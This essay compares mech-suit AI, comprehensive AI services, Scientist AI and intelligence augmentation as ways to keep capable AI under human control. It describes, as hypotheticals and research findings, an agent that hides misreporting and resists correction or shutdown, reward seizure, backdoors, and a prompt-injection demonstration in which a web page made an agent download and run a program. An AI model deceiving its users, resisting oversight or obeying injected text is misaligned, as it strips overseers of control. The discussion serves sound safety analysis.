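# AI as "mech suits", comprehensive AI services, Scientist AI and intelligence augmentation: a comparison

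## Why AI agents worry these authors, and the terms they use

The leading AI companies are building AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code are commercial examples. Four proposals describe how people could have the benefits of very capable AI without handing control to agents.

The oldest of the four ideas is intelligence augmentation, which means raising human intellectual ability with tools, training, interfaces or biology rather than building independent machine minds. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote its founding texts in 1960 and 1962. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) dates from 2019, when Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general capability could come from a growing set of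 AI services. Each service does a bounded task, and some of them develop new services. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, took up the subject in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). In a January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he said developers should build "mecha suits for the human mind", meaning AI that enlarges what a person can do while responding regularly to that person's intent. A month later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. This system would explain and predict the world with calibrated probabilities and have no goals of its own. (Calibrated means that of the things it rates 70% likely, about 70% turn out true.) The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, helped develop deep learning, the method behind current AI.

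The proposals differ on who stays in charge, what to forbid and how, and what happens when competitors build agents anyway.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units with a number called a weight on each connection. Nobody writes its rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, and the model gradually comes to represent patterns in its data.

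In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Doing this over an enormous body of writing teaches it grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. It also teaches the model to continue a text as its writer would have. Bengio and colleagues see a problem even at this stage, because people have goals and some of them lie. A model that can imitate any writer in its training data can imitate these traits too, and its developers cannot foresee every prompt that would lead it to do so.

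The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or whole attempts at a task and each receives a score, called the reward. The score comes from people or from a program, often a second neural network trained to predict people's ratings. Training then shifts the weights towards behaviour that gets higher rewards. The aim is to find the policy (the rule that turns what the system observes into what it does) with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, which favours planning.

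Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained only on next-word prediction is not goal-directed, because it has no preference about how the world turns out. Further training on instructions and human ratings typically gives it such a preference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from work done after the prediction stage and from extra computing power at the time of use.

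Neither stage lets a model take actions, but a fairly simple program around it does. The program puts a goal into the model's input and prompts it for the next step. The model outputs a line of text, which the program treats as a command, such as opening a file, running a search or sending a message. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the input and prompts the model again. Researchers call such a program scaffolding, and this loop of acting and observing makes the whole system an agent. Bengio and colleagues point out that scaffolding works even on a pure text predictor, because if the prompt contains a goal, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. So inspecting the model alone isn't enough to tell whether a system is an agent.

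### From a goal to a loss of control

Drexler, Buterin and Bengio respond to the same worry, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is AI, or a combination of humans and AI, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Licklider and Engelbart were instead concerned mainly with how people could solve harder problems, and the safety case for augmentation came later.

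Suppose, for example, that a blogger asks a very capable agent to raise her number of subscribers and leaves it running.

1. The agent pursues something slightly different from what she wants. She hopes for people who enjoy her writing; she asked for a number. Ten thousand fake accounts would raise the number. The general name for this gap between what an AI system in fact pursues and what its makers or users want is misalignment.
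2. Whatever the goal, some intermediate aims help with it. Good posts bring subscribers, and so would money, computing power and access to other people's mailing lists. So would staying switched on, since an agent that is off adds no subscribers. Philosophers call these instrumental goals.
3. The blogger notices the fake accounts and decides to rewrite the instructions. Judged by the goal the agent has now, new instructions mean fewer subscribers, so her correction is an obstacle.
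4. If the agent is weaker than the people who can stop it, open resistance fails and concealment works better. It removes the accounts, reports that all is well and waits for a method she will not spot.

This requires a goal, enough foresight to see what helps or hinders it, and enough means to act on that foresight, but not malice, a survival instinct or consciousness. Bengio and colleagues add that any bargain between people and such a system would be stable only while the system still needed people.

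The first step has the best support. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways that goals go wrong. In goal misspecification, the stated objective leaves something out, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In goal misgeneralization, the objective is right but the system learns the wrong thing from it. In their example, researchers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A small gap between the measure a system is given and what people intended gets worse as the system becomes more capable, because a system that optimizes a flawed measure harder will find the cases where the two differ.

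The same paper makes a stronger and much less settled claim, that a sufficiently clever agent trained on rewards would seize the source of the rewards. Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a bear cub that a trainer teaches tricks by handing it fish. When the cub grows into a grizzly, it sees that it can simply take the fish. A generalist AI agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and the agent can affect that computer. Overwriting the number would earn more reward than doing the task honestly, indefinitely, as long as nobody switched the machine off. Bengio and colleagues argue that the agent would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

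Drexler disagrees, holding that reinforcement learning systems do not seek their training rewards. In his view, the reward is a signal that developers use to shape a product, and the product need not seek it. The coin experiment does not fit either view well. The agent picked up an aim its trainers never intended, which is a problem for anyone relying on training to instil the right goal, but that aim was to reach a place in the level, not to get reward for its own sake.

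Drexler also says the argument about instrumental goals does not apply to every goal. Bostrom's book pairs it with the thesis that a system of nearly any intelligence can have nearly any goal. If so, Drexler replies, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal, and not every small goal gives it a reason to seek survival and resources. A system asked to translate one document by noon gains nothing from being switched on next week. The blogger's agent is dangerous partly because "more subscribers" is a goal that is never finished.

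Experiments have not settled the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight worrying properties and rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with several independent demonstrations, though it was unclear whether the models were deceiving in pursuit of a goal or reproducing a pattern that an artificial prompt had set up. Two studies of self-replication gave conflicting results. No study was close enough to real conditions of use to score highly for realism, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly run a realistic study of the most dangerous properties.

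Their review finds that the evidence leans against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what circumstances they are in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, reports that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. The difference may come from what researchers measured, since benchmarks of self-knowledge struggle to separate awareness from memorised text. The report also judges that current systems lack the capabilities needed for a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and the review covers models only up to mid-2025, so neither covers the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

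People can also lose control of AI that has no misaligned goals. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where a system works against oversight, from passive loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI because their rivals do or because they trust it, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. Removing goals from AI would do little to prevent this.

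### Four properties behind one word

The word "agent" can imply many attributes. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of 21 scholarly works, lists autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals and coordination with other agents, among others. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats such attributes as matters of degree, with separate scales for the complexity of an agent's goals and the range of tasks it can handle. Four properties matter most for the four proposals, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

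One is acting on the world, for example by sending messages, moving money, running code or driving a motor. An industrial robot does this, unlike a pocket calculator. The boundary isn't sharp, because a system that only produces text can still influence the people who read it.

Another is working for a long time without human input. An industrial robot may do this, and so might a program that reads scientific papers all year and writes popular books. Neither needs any view about how the world should be.

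An open-ended goal has no natural end and no limit on the resources that would help achieve it. "Translate this document" is a bounded goal, while "Increase my subscriber count" is open-ended, even if the agent stops every ten minutes to ask permission.

The last property is goal-directedness, which means selecting outputs for the effects they will have on the world. For example, two election forecasters might each publish one number a day. One publishes the number that the polls best support, and the other publishes whichever number will bring out its favoured candidate's voters. Only the second is goal-directed, even though neither can do anything except publish a number and a reader may be unable to tell them apart. The first forecaster's number may also shift votes, but the forecaster did not choose it for that effect.

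The main objection in each proposal is to a different one of these properties. Buterin objects to long stretches without human involvement. He allows a mech suit to act on the world as forcefully as its user likes, and argues in *d/acc* that it would cause no catastrophe its user did not want, because it keeps responding to that user. Drexler objects to open-ended goals. He accepts agents as one class of product among many, so long as their tasks, resources and time are limited. Bengio objects to goal-directedness, which he counts as one of three ingredients of agency, along with intelligence and the ability to act, though his design also restricts the ability to act. Augmentation fits this scheme least well. The objection there, so far as there is one, is to a machine acting on the world in a person's place instead of making the person more able.

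The proposals can therefore disagree about the same software. Drexler could accept a program as a service if it spends the night fixing a listed set of bugs within a set budget and then stops. Buterin's concern would be that it works for eight hours without consulting anyone. A mech suit that continually adjusts itself to get its wearer what she wants chooses its outputs for their effects, which Bengio wants to prevent.

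### Bostrom's oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In 2014, Bostrom sorted AI systems into four categories, which he called castes. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter on them, summarizes the categories. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A tool is software that does not behave like an agent. Scientist AI falls near the border between oracle and tool, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge its similarity to earlier work on oracles. Drexler's services resemble a large collection of tools with some short-lived genies among them. A mech suit is something like a genie that receives frequent commands. Augmentation doesn't fit any of these categories, because Bostrom was classifying machines and augmentation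 changes the person.

Bostrom did not claim that the gentler-sounding types are safer. All four could more or less emulate one another, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do, and a genie that obeys one person is only as safe as that person. The difference between a genie and a sovereign is small. An oracle might be a mere tool, or it might be a full agent that people allow only to talk. The guide to the chapter reproduces an old argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a superintelligent oracle must be an agent of some sort. He argued that to find good answers it has to decide what to learn and how to think, and that it needs goals to decide this well. Bengio's proposal depends on Yudkowsky being wrong.

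The guide also distinguishes how far a system acts on preferences from how much continuing say people have in what it does. The castes mix these together. The two tend to trade off, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it has to direct itself. A daily check would slow a system little if it did a vast amount of work in between, but approving every decision about how it uses its own resources could make it very slow, perhaps too slow to keep up with systems that act without approval.

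## Buterin's "mech suits": AI that a person keeps steering

A mecha is a giant robot from Japanese comics and animation with a human pilot inside. The machine multiplies the pilot's strength and goes where the pilot steers it. Buterin wants AI to multiply a person's thinking in the same way, with the person still steering. He calls the idea "far from original to me" in *d/acc*, and his version has changed a good deal since 2023.

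### From a 2023 essay to a working setup

Buterin arrived at "mech suits" by ruling out two other approaches. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that superintelligent AI might kill everyone, and that even a friendly one would probably keep people as pets. One way to avoid this is to let a single international body build the AI and stop everyone else from doing so. He ran nine polls across three social media platforms, and in each one most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolize it. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute replied in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that people who follow Buterin already tend to dislike central control, so the result was unsurprising.

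The other way is to have many competing AIs, so that none dominates. Buterin doubted that such a balance would last, because the strongest AI could improve itself and pull ahead. That left tools that enhance human thinking and, in time, a merger of people with machines. His near-term example was drawing software. The best-known image generators made a finished picture from one written request. He preferred something like an AI version of Photoshop, where the artist or the AI makes a rough draft and the two then improve it together.

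The essay also introduced d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin's examples include air filtering and quick vaccines against pandemics, secure hardware against hackers, and tools that help people spot scams. He thinks the two aims support each other, because free and decentralized societies do best where attack is hard, as in mountainous Switzerland. If AI advances too fast for d/acc to be enough, he would add legal liability for users and, failing that, a way to pause industrial AI hardware.

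Buterin later admitted that the merger with machines had little connection to this programme in 2023. He tied them together in *d/acc*, in January 2025, contrasting his "mecha suits" with new forms of "self-sustaining intelligent life". A few weeks earlier, according to BlockTempo (2025), he had defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that, given robot bodies, could keep civilization running by itself if every human suddenly vanished. Today's AI is a tool that depends on constant human input, whereas AGI in this sense would be a self-sufficient form of life, a prospect he found frightening.

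Five days after *d/acc*, he condensed the idea into a post on X, which CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks* reproduces. In the post he called the wrong kind of AI "independent self-replicating intelligent life". He saw the danger as building that life without also building the suits, which leaves room for a world that has both. In the replies he distinguished two uses of the word "agent". Sometimes it means an AI that makes complicated plans and runs for days with no human involved. More often, he said, it just means a chatbot that replaces menus and buttons, which he thought was great.

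On 11 August 2025, Buterin added that giving people more ways to step in produces better results as well as more safety. He wrote that the better results hold "now for quite a while going forward" (Coinspeaker, 2025). If human input improves the product, companies have a commercial reason to keep people involved. Buterin allowed that this reason might run out, though he offered no measurements either way.

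Buterin wrote two posts about the direction of AI development in February 2026. The first answered a suggestion from the co-founder of a rival blockchain that he work on AGI. As RNWY's *Vitalik Buterin Says the AI Agent Economy Needs Reputation Infrastructure* (2026) reports, he called that phrase mistaken because it is "fundamentally undifferentiated", meaning that it names something to reach first without specifying which kind of AI to build. Ten days later, a developer using the name Sigil announced an AI that he said earned its own keep, improved itself and copied itself without a human, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes. Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", as ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes him. Feedback distance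 is a more useful notion than autonomy for his purposes because it is a matter of degree, measured by how much the AI does before a person's reaction reaches it.

In a talk that March, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he compared the AI he wants to a bicycle for the mind, not a car whose passenger goes to sleep. He also argued, apart from any concern about catastrophe, that people want to have a role and to affect the things they care about, and that a life of consuming what machines produce would not satisfy them even with a guaranteed income.

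### Three stages

*d/acc* sets out the path in three stages:

1. Today, developers build AI as tools, not as highly autonomous agents.
2. Next, they use virtual reality, myoelectrics and brain-computer interfaces to tighten the feedback between people and AI. Myoelectric sensors pick up the electrical signals of muscles, for instance at the wrist. A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer.
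3. Over time, superintelligence arrives as "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us".

Most people would accept the first stage, but Buterin thinks it can't last. He expects that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, unless a world government polices every small group with a few graphics chips. People who work their tools by hand could not compete with it. Staying at the first stage would therefore mean losing slowly, which is his reason for the second and third.

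The later steps in *My techno-optimism*, which Buterin admits get "weird", go beyond implants and include changing the brain through biology and eventually uploading minds to computers. He says uploading would also reduce the problem of protecting human bodies to making backups.

Buterin attaches no dates to the stages, and he thinks superintelligence could take five years or fifty. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* reported in August 2025 that Neuralink, Synchron and other companies were moving into human trials of brain-computer interfaces, but that reading emotions reliably with a consumer device, especially one outside the skull, was still a research problem. The second stage looks like ordinary technical progress if there are fifty years to reach it, but if superintelligence arrives in five, most people would still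 be using keyboards.

### What milliseconds would speed up

Buterin says that brain-computer interfaces could cut the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. In this loop, the machine produces something, the person takes it in, decides what she thinks of it and expresses a response, and the machine acts on that response.

Suppose she takes two seconds to read a suggestion, five to decide whether she agrees and three to type a correction, which makes ten seconds a round. An interface that picked up the correction from her brain would remove the typing, and one that also delivered the suggestion directly to her brain might remove the reading. She would still need five seconds to decide. A round could take milliseconds only if she made no deliberate judgement.

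Some reactions, such as a flicker of dislike or a shift of attention, come before deliberation. In August 2025 Buterin wished for a device that would use them. It would show him a piece of work as the AI generated it, detect how he felt about each part and adjust the work accordingly. This is plausible for a picture, where a quick feeling that the sky is too green gives the AI most of the information it needs. It would work badly for a plan to refinance a company, because a quick feeling won't reveal an error on page forty that will matter in two years.

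The gap in speed makes this worse. A system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does almost seventeen minutes' worth of human thinking in one second. If the person sent it a signal every millisecond, it would do only one second's worth between signals, but she can't form a thousand opinions a second. Most of the signals would repeat earlier ones, and between her actual decisions the system would act on a prediction of what she wants.

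Buterin also says that a direct interface would reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to gather facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. This claim doesn't depend on saving milliseconds and is easier to believe. People let software run unattended partly because stepping in is a nuisance, and they would probably correct it more often if doing so took almost no effort.

### Limits, local models and double confirmation

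Buterin's description of the large language model (LLM) setup on his own computer, *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), is the most detailed account of what a mech suit would look like now. He wrote it partly in response to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. Security researchers had shown that an OpenClaw agent could change its own critical settings without asking anyone. In one demonstration, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer told their agent to summarize some web pages, one of which contained a command to download and run a program.

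Regular attention to the user's wishes doesn't solve this kind of problem, because the agent mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction. Buterin instead limits what the agent can do. He runs most of his AI in a sandbox, where programs can see only the files he has listed. The AI reaches his email and messages through a small program he wrote. The AI can read them all and send messages to Buterin himself, but a message to anyone else waits until he approves it in a separate window.

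He recommends the same arrangement for money. An AI connected to a cryptocurrency wallet might spend up to $100 a day on its own and need a person's confirmation for anything beyond that. For risky actions in general, he proposes requiring both a human and an AI model to agree, with a human override that is slow or awkward to use. In the March talk he also raised the possibility of confirmation from an independent model. He tested the idea, more or less by accident, when he asked his assistant to send a scam email as a demonstration. The model refused the first time and warned him to reconsider the second time.

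Buterin wants people to be able to change the AI itself as well as its output. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run the models on their own machine and alter them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, and Buterin wants better tools to make this normal. He also prefers models that are good at revising existing work to those that only create from scratch. He wants users to be able to correct the AI continuously while it works, and the AI to adjust in real time.

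Running everything locally limits what the AI can do. Buterin's laptop runs Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight model, at 90 tokens (word fragments) per second, and he finds anything below 50 too annoying to use. The model handles simple programs well, but it gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when it is 2,768 km. It also failed repeatedly on a piece of specialized cryptographic code, so he sent the problem to Claude, a commercial model that runs on its maker's computers, which solved it at the first attempt. He concedes that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most, including programming. As a compromise, he proposes that a local model under the person's control stay in charge, strip out private information and pass hard questions to a stronger remote model rented from a company.

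Buterin describes a different way for groups to steer AI, which he calls deep funding, and applies it to dividing money among open-source projects. Each juror receives a small random sample of questions, such as whether project A or project B did more for some outcome, and by how much. Anyone may submit an AI model that answers all the questions, and the final answer is the mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers. This lets people steer without reviewing every decision. A model could still match the jurors on the sampled questions and be wrong on others, but its developer cannot know in advance which questions the jurors will get.

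### The safety argument, premise by premise

Buterin's claim that a mech suit would not cause a catastrophe its user did not want takes one sentence in *d/acc*. Written out, the reasoning needs more than that:

1. The system turns to the user often enough that nothing disastrous and irreversible can happen in between.
2. Each time, the user sees what the system is doing and understands it well enough to object.
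3. When the user objects, the system really changes course.
4. Therefore, if the system causes a catastrophe, the user has accepted it.

In the 2023 essay, Buterin made a more modest claim that is easier to defend than the flat "would not" of 2025. He wrote that human feedback at each step reduces the incentive to hand high-level planning to the AI, and so reduces the chance that it does something completely at odds with human values. If a person decides where the work goes next, the AI has less need for a long-range goal of its own.

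The argument explicitly excludes malicious users, since a suit that faithfully serves a murderer will help with murder. Against them, Buterin relies on d/acc's defences, which he wants to work without assuming that the good guys are in charge. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster and grants that liability would not apply to them. The defences would therefore have to work against well-funded users who are beyond the reach of the courts.

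Nielsen doubts that defence can always keep up. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and are trivial to make once someone knows how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he thinks the only workable policy is probably not to learn them, and d/acc has no method for that. Mech suits would make the problem harder because they would raise the ability of everyone who might look for these recipes.

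The model's refusal of the scam email suggests that it could act as a check on its user. But a user who runs an open-weight model on a machine she controls can retrain it until it stops refusing. Being able to edit the model protects her from the company that made it, and also removes a protection other people had against her.

The AI may ask its user for approval every few minutes and get a yes each time from someone who has stopped paying attention. Buterin writes that people can be absent-minded or easy to trick. Requiring a second approval from a model helps to the extent that the person and the model make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves one bad action in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both will approve only one in a hundred. But if the model is fooled half the time when the person is, because the same convincing fake invoice deceives both, the figure is one in twenty.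 Buterin hopes that people and models fail in distinct ways, and he gives some reason to think so. People don't study databases of past scams, and models are open to attacks that someone has optimized against them.

A second approver helps little with a long series of steps that are each harmless, and people approve requests more carelessly as the requests multiply. The $100 allowance is a sensible response, since it saves the user's attention for larger sums. But it also lets the AI act alone, and people will be tempted to raise the limit as they come to trust their AI. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), Buterin and his interviewers, Sophia Dew and Binji Pande, discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and the value of continuing to learn and think for oneself. That is good advice, but it makes the system's safety depend on its users' habits.

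**A model with hidden aims.** Like the blogger's agent, a misaligned mech suit that was too weak to resist openly would promptly obey every correction from its user and wait until it could resist. Frequent steering would then show that the system changes course when she objects, but not that it always will.

Steering still makes the hidden aim harder to pursue, because short tasks in a sandbox leave little room for long schemes. Buterin lists a related danger, the backdoor, which a model's creator deliberately trains into it so that a certain trigger makes it act in the creator's interests. Running the model at home doesn't remove a backdoor. Buterin points out that almost all open models are open-weight and not open-source, so the user has the finished model but cannot inspect how its makers produced it.

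A second, independent model might catch hidden faults in the first. This check works fairly well against backdoors, because two companies are unlikely to plant the same trigger. It is weaker against faults that come from training. In his March talk, Buterin complained that the world has at most about twenty models "that really are more like three of them", and that open-source models generally learn from the outputs of the leading ones and from the same data. A second model trained this way may repeat the first one's mistake.

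### Toolmakers and the cost of merging

Nielsen's main disagreement is about who would control the suits. He argues that technology concentrates control among toolmakers, even when the tools are open source. He could in principle modify his web browser, since its code is public, but like nearly everyone he uses what he is given, because few people have the skill and fewer have the time. This matters more as more of a person's thinking runs through such tools. Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work on brain-computer interfaces because these devices could read and write people's minds. If Nielsen is right, such a movement would protect people from secretive companies but still leave most of them dependent on a small number of experts.

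Nielsen considers the objection that a superintelligent AI could rewrite anyone's browser on request. He thinks this would give back some control, though not much, because saying precisely what one wants is a rare skill. The same difficulty applies to mech suits, which can follow a wearer's intent only as well as she can form and convey it. Tighter feedback helps, since people often find it easier to recognize what they want than to describe it in advance.

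Nielsen also asks who would pay. Buterin's message appeals to developers because it gives them something to build, while much of the AI safety movement just tells them to stop. Nielsen finds this attractive but doubts that it is enough, because markets undersupply safety. He notes that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin's claim that human input also improves the product partly answers this concern, as long as the claim remains true.

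Merging with AI may also defeat Buterin's purpose, which is a future that is both superintelligent and human, in which people keep real influence over the world. By the last stage of the merger, the machine would do most of the thinking. According to BlockTempo, Buterin has said that artificial superintelligence exists once keeping a human in the loop adds no value, a point that chess programs reached only in the last decade or so. If the human part of a merged system also added nothing, the person would no longer be steering it.

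Buterin could answer that the person contributes aims rather than skill, just as the owner of a chess program decides whether to play at all. But a device that writes to the brain can change aims too. If it gradually altered what its owner wanted, it could still follow her intent perfectly, and by the standard of the safety argument, nothing would have gone wrong. Uploading raises the older question of whether a copy of someone's mind is that person or only something that remembers being her. If the copy is not that person, the last step replaces people with machines.

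Buterin acknowledges that these steps are irreversible and may give the powerful more advantages over everyone else, but he argues that such problems are worse with superintelligent AIs that operate independently of people. That is a good reply to the worry about inequality, since an independent AI could leave everybody powerless. It is a weaker reply to the worry about losing the person, because people an AI kept as pets might still have their own minds.

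## Intelligence augmentation, from Licklider and Engelbart to brain enhancement

Buterin describes a path for mech suits that starts with better software and ends with changes to the brain. Researchers had worked on both ideas long before him, mostly separately. Some improved the tools, notations and habits people think with, while others wanted to change people themselves, with devices that connect to the brain or with biology.

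### Ashby's amplifier

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. His *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) compares mental work in his day with physical work under the Romans. A Roman engineer with a heavy load to move could look for a stronger slave, or think of breeding one, but the great gain came when people learned to use power from outside the body. A modern workman controls about a thousand horsepower with muscles that supply a tenth of one, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The same ratio applied to an average IQ of 100 would give an IQ of a million.

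Ashby took intelligence to be the power to select. The hard part of solving a problem is picking out the right answer, because possible answers are easy to produce. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as a code, spell out any given 13-symbol equation over 100,000 times a second. A person can amplify his power to select by choosing something that will do the choosing. Suppose he picks one of two plumbers, Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000.

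A machine could do the same with a social problem. In Ashby's example, people specify fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. They connect the machine to the economy, and it keeps forcing changes until all these conditions hold. Ashby had built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, which tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest in the centre. Once the designer has built and connected such a machine, the rest is automatic from his point of view.

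This is a goal-directed system that acts on the world with no further human input. It would settle on any society that met the three conditions, including one that had deported its unemployed, and it would search by trial and error on real people. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* defines the concept as raising the power of selection beyond the intelligence of whatever controls the process, which anyone worried about misalignment would call the problem. The later augmentation tradition kept Ashby's phrase without adopting the kind of machine he described.

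### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted computers to take part in people's thinking as it happened. In the spring and summer of 1957 he had recorded what he did in the hours he counted as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he needed to compare six sets of results on how noise affects the understanding of speech, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. Converting the figures took him several hours, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take.

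Licklider was both the study's only subject and its observer, and he admitted that he mainly kept records, so we can infer little about anyone else from the 85% figure. But his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that preparation takes up much of a researcher's time and that machines could do most of it.

Licklider named the partnership after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and display the results. This required much faster exchanges than the computers of 1960 allowed. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives twenty feet of printed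 numbers after 47 seconds of calculation, by which time the battle is over. In Buterin's terms, the feedback distance is about a week.

Licklider did not think it was enough to have a person somewhere in the system. Some large military systems of the time had begun as attempts at full automation. Their operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". The wearer of a mech suit could end up in the same position if their main job became approving requests.

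Licklider expected the partnership to end. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. A group advising the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He was making the case for a research programme and looked forward to the interim as the most creative period in human history. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He didn't say who would set them afterwards, though someone relying on the partnership for safety would need to know what happens when it ends.

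### Engelbart's system, and a brick

Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), began with the question of what exactly to improve. Nobody writes a memo or drives through traffic with inborn abilities alone. People rely on four kinds of help:

- artifacts, meaning physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers
- language, which covers both the concepts a person divides the world into and the symbols attached to them
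- methodology, the procedures and rules of thumb for organizing work
- training, which makes a person skilled enough to use the other three.

Engelbart treated all of this as one system, the H-LAM/T system (Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained). He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage the user moved it across. Rearranging a draft would take almost no effort, so a writer could put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later. She could also keep more complicated files, since they would be easy to update, and those files would make other ways of working possible. A small change in a tool can therefore alter much larger abilities, but only if the person's methods and training change too.

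This also let him accept Ashby's phrase "intelligence amplifier". Colleagues had joked that he was looking for one, but he at first rejected the term because he hoped to match existing human intelligence better to its problems, not to make people more intelligent. In the sense he later accepted, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and tools, and nobody's native intelligence rises.

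To test whether tools affect thinking, Engelbart made a pencil harder to use by tying it to a brick, then timed how long it took to write the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large writing | 42 seconds |

Engelbart then asked how civilization would have developed if every pencil had been as awkward as that. Record-keeping, commerce and government would have been different. Fewer people would have attempted long written arguments, because writing them would have been so tiring. He concluded that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads shape both their language and their thought. He measured writing speed with an untrained hand, but the step from there to a different civilization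 is a thought experiment. He claimed only that it gave the idea a little intuitive support.

Engelbart's strategy was to start with the people who make the tools. His centre at the Stanford Research Institute, whose sponsors included NASA and the US defence research agency ARPA, planned its later work around a "bootstrap community". Members would use the tools they were building in their own research, so that each improvement would help them make the next. This resembles the feedback loop people worry about in AI, where systems speed up the development of their successors. But Engelbart's loop could go no faster than its members could learn new ways of working. That limit keeps people involved and is also a handicap against a competitor whose loop doesn't depend on human learning.

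### New operations to think with

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen brought machine learning into this tradition. They distinguished two ways a computer can help a person think. In cognitive outsourcing, the person asks a question and gets an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. In cognitive transformation, the person gains a new operation to think with. Someone who knows Photoshop well can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer", which nobody could have thought before the software existed. Analytic geometry, which represents shapes with equations, similarly gave mathematicians new operations to think with after Descartes published it in 1637.

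Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter, 64 pixels by 64, takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to generate a letter from just 40 numbers, which work as a compact description of the font. To make a bolding tool, the user picks some bold fonts and some that aren't bold. The program averages the descriptions in each group and subtracts one average from the other. If z is the description of the font she is working on, the bolder version is

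z′ = z + α(b − n),

where b is the average of the bold fonts, n is the average of the others, and α sets how far to go. She can make a tool for any quality in the same way, for example by sorting fonts with and without serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters).

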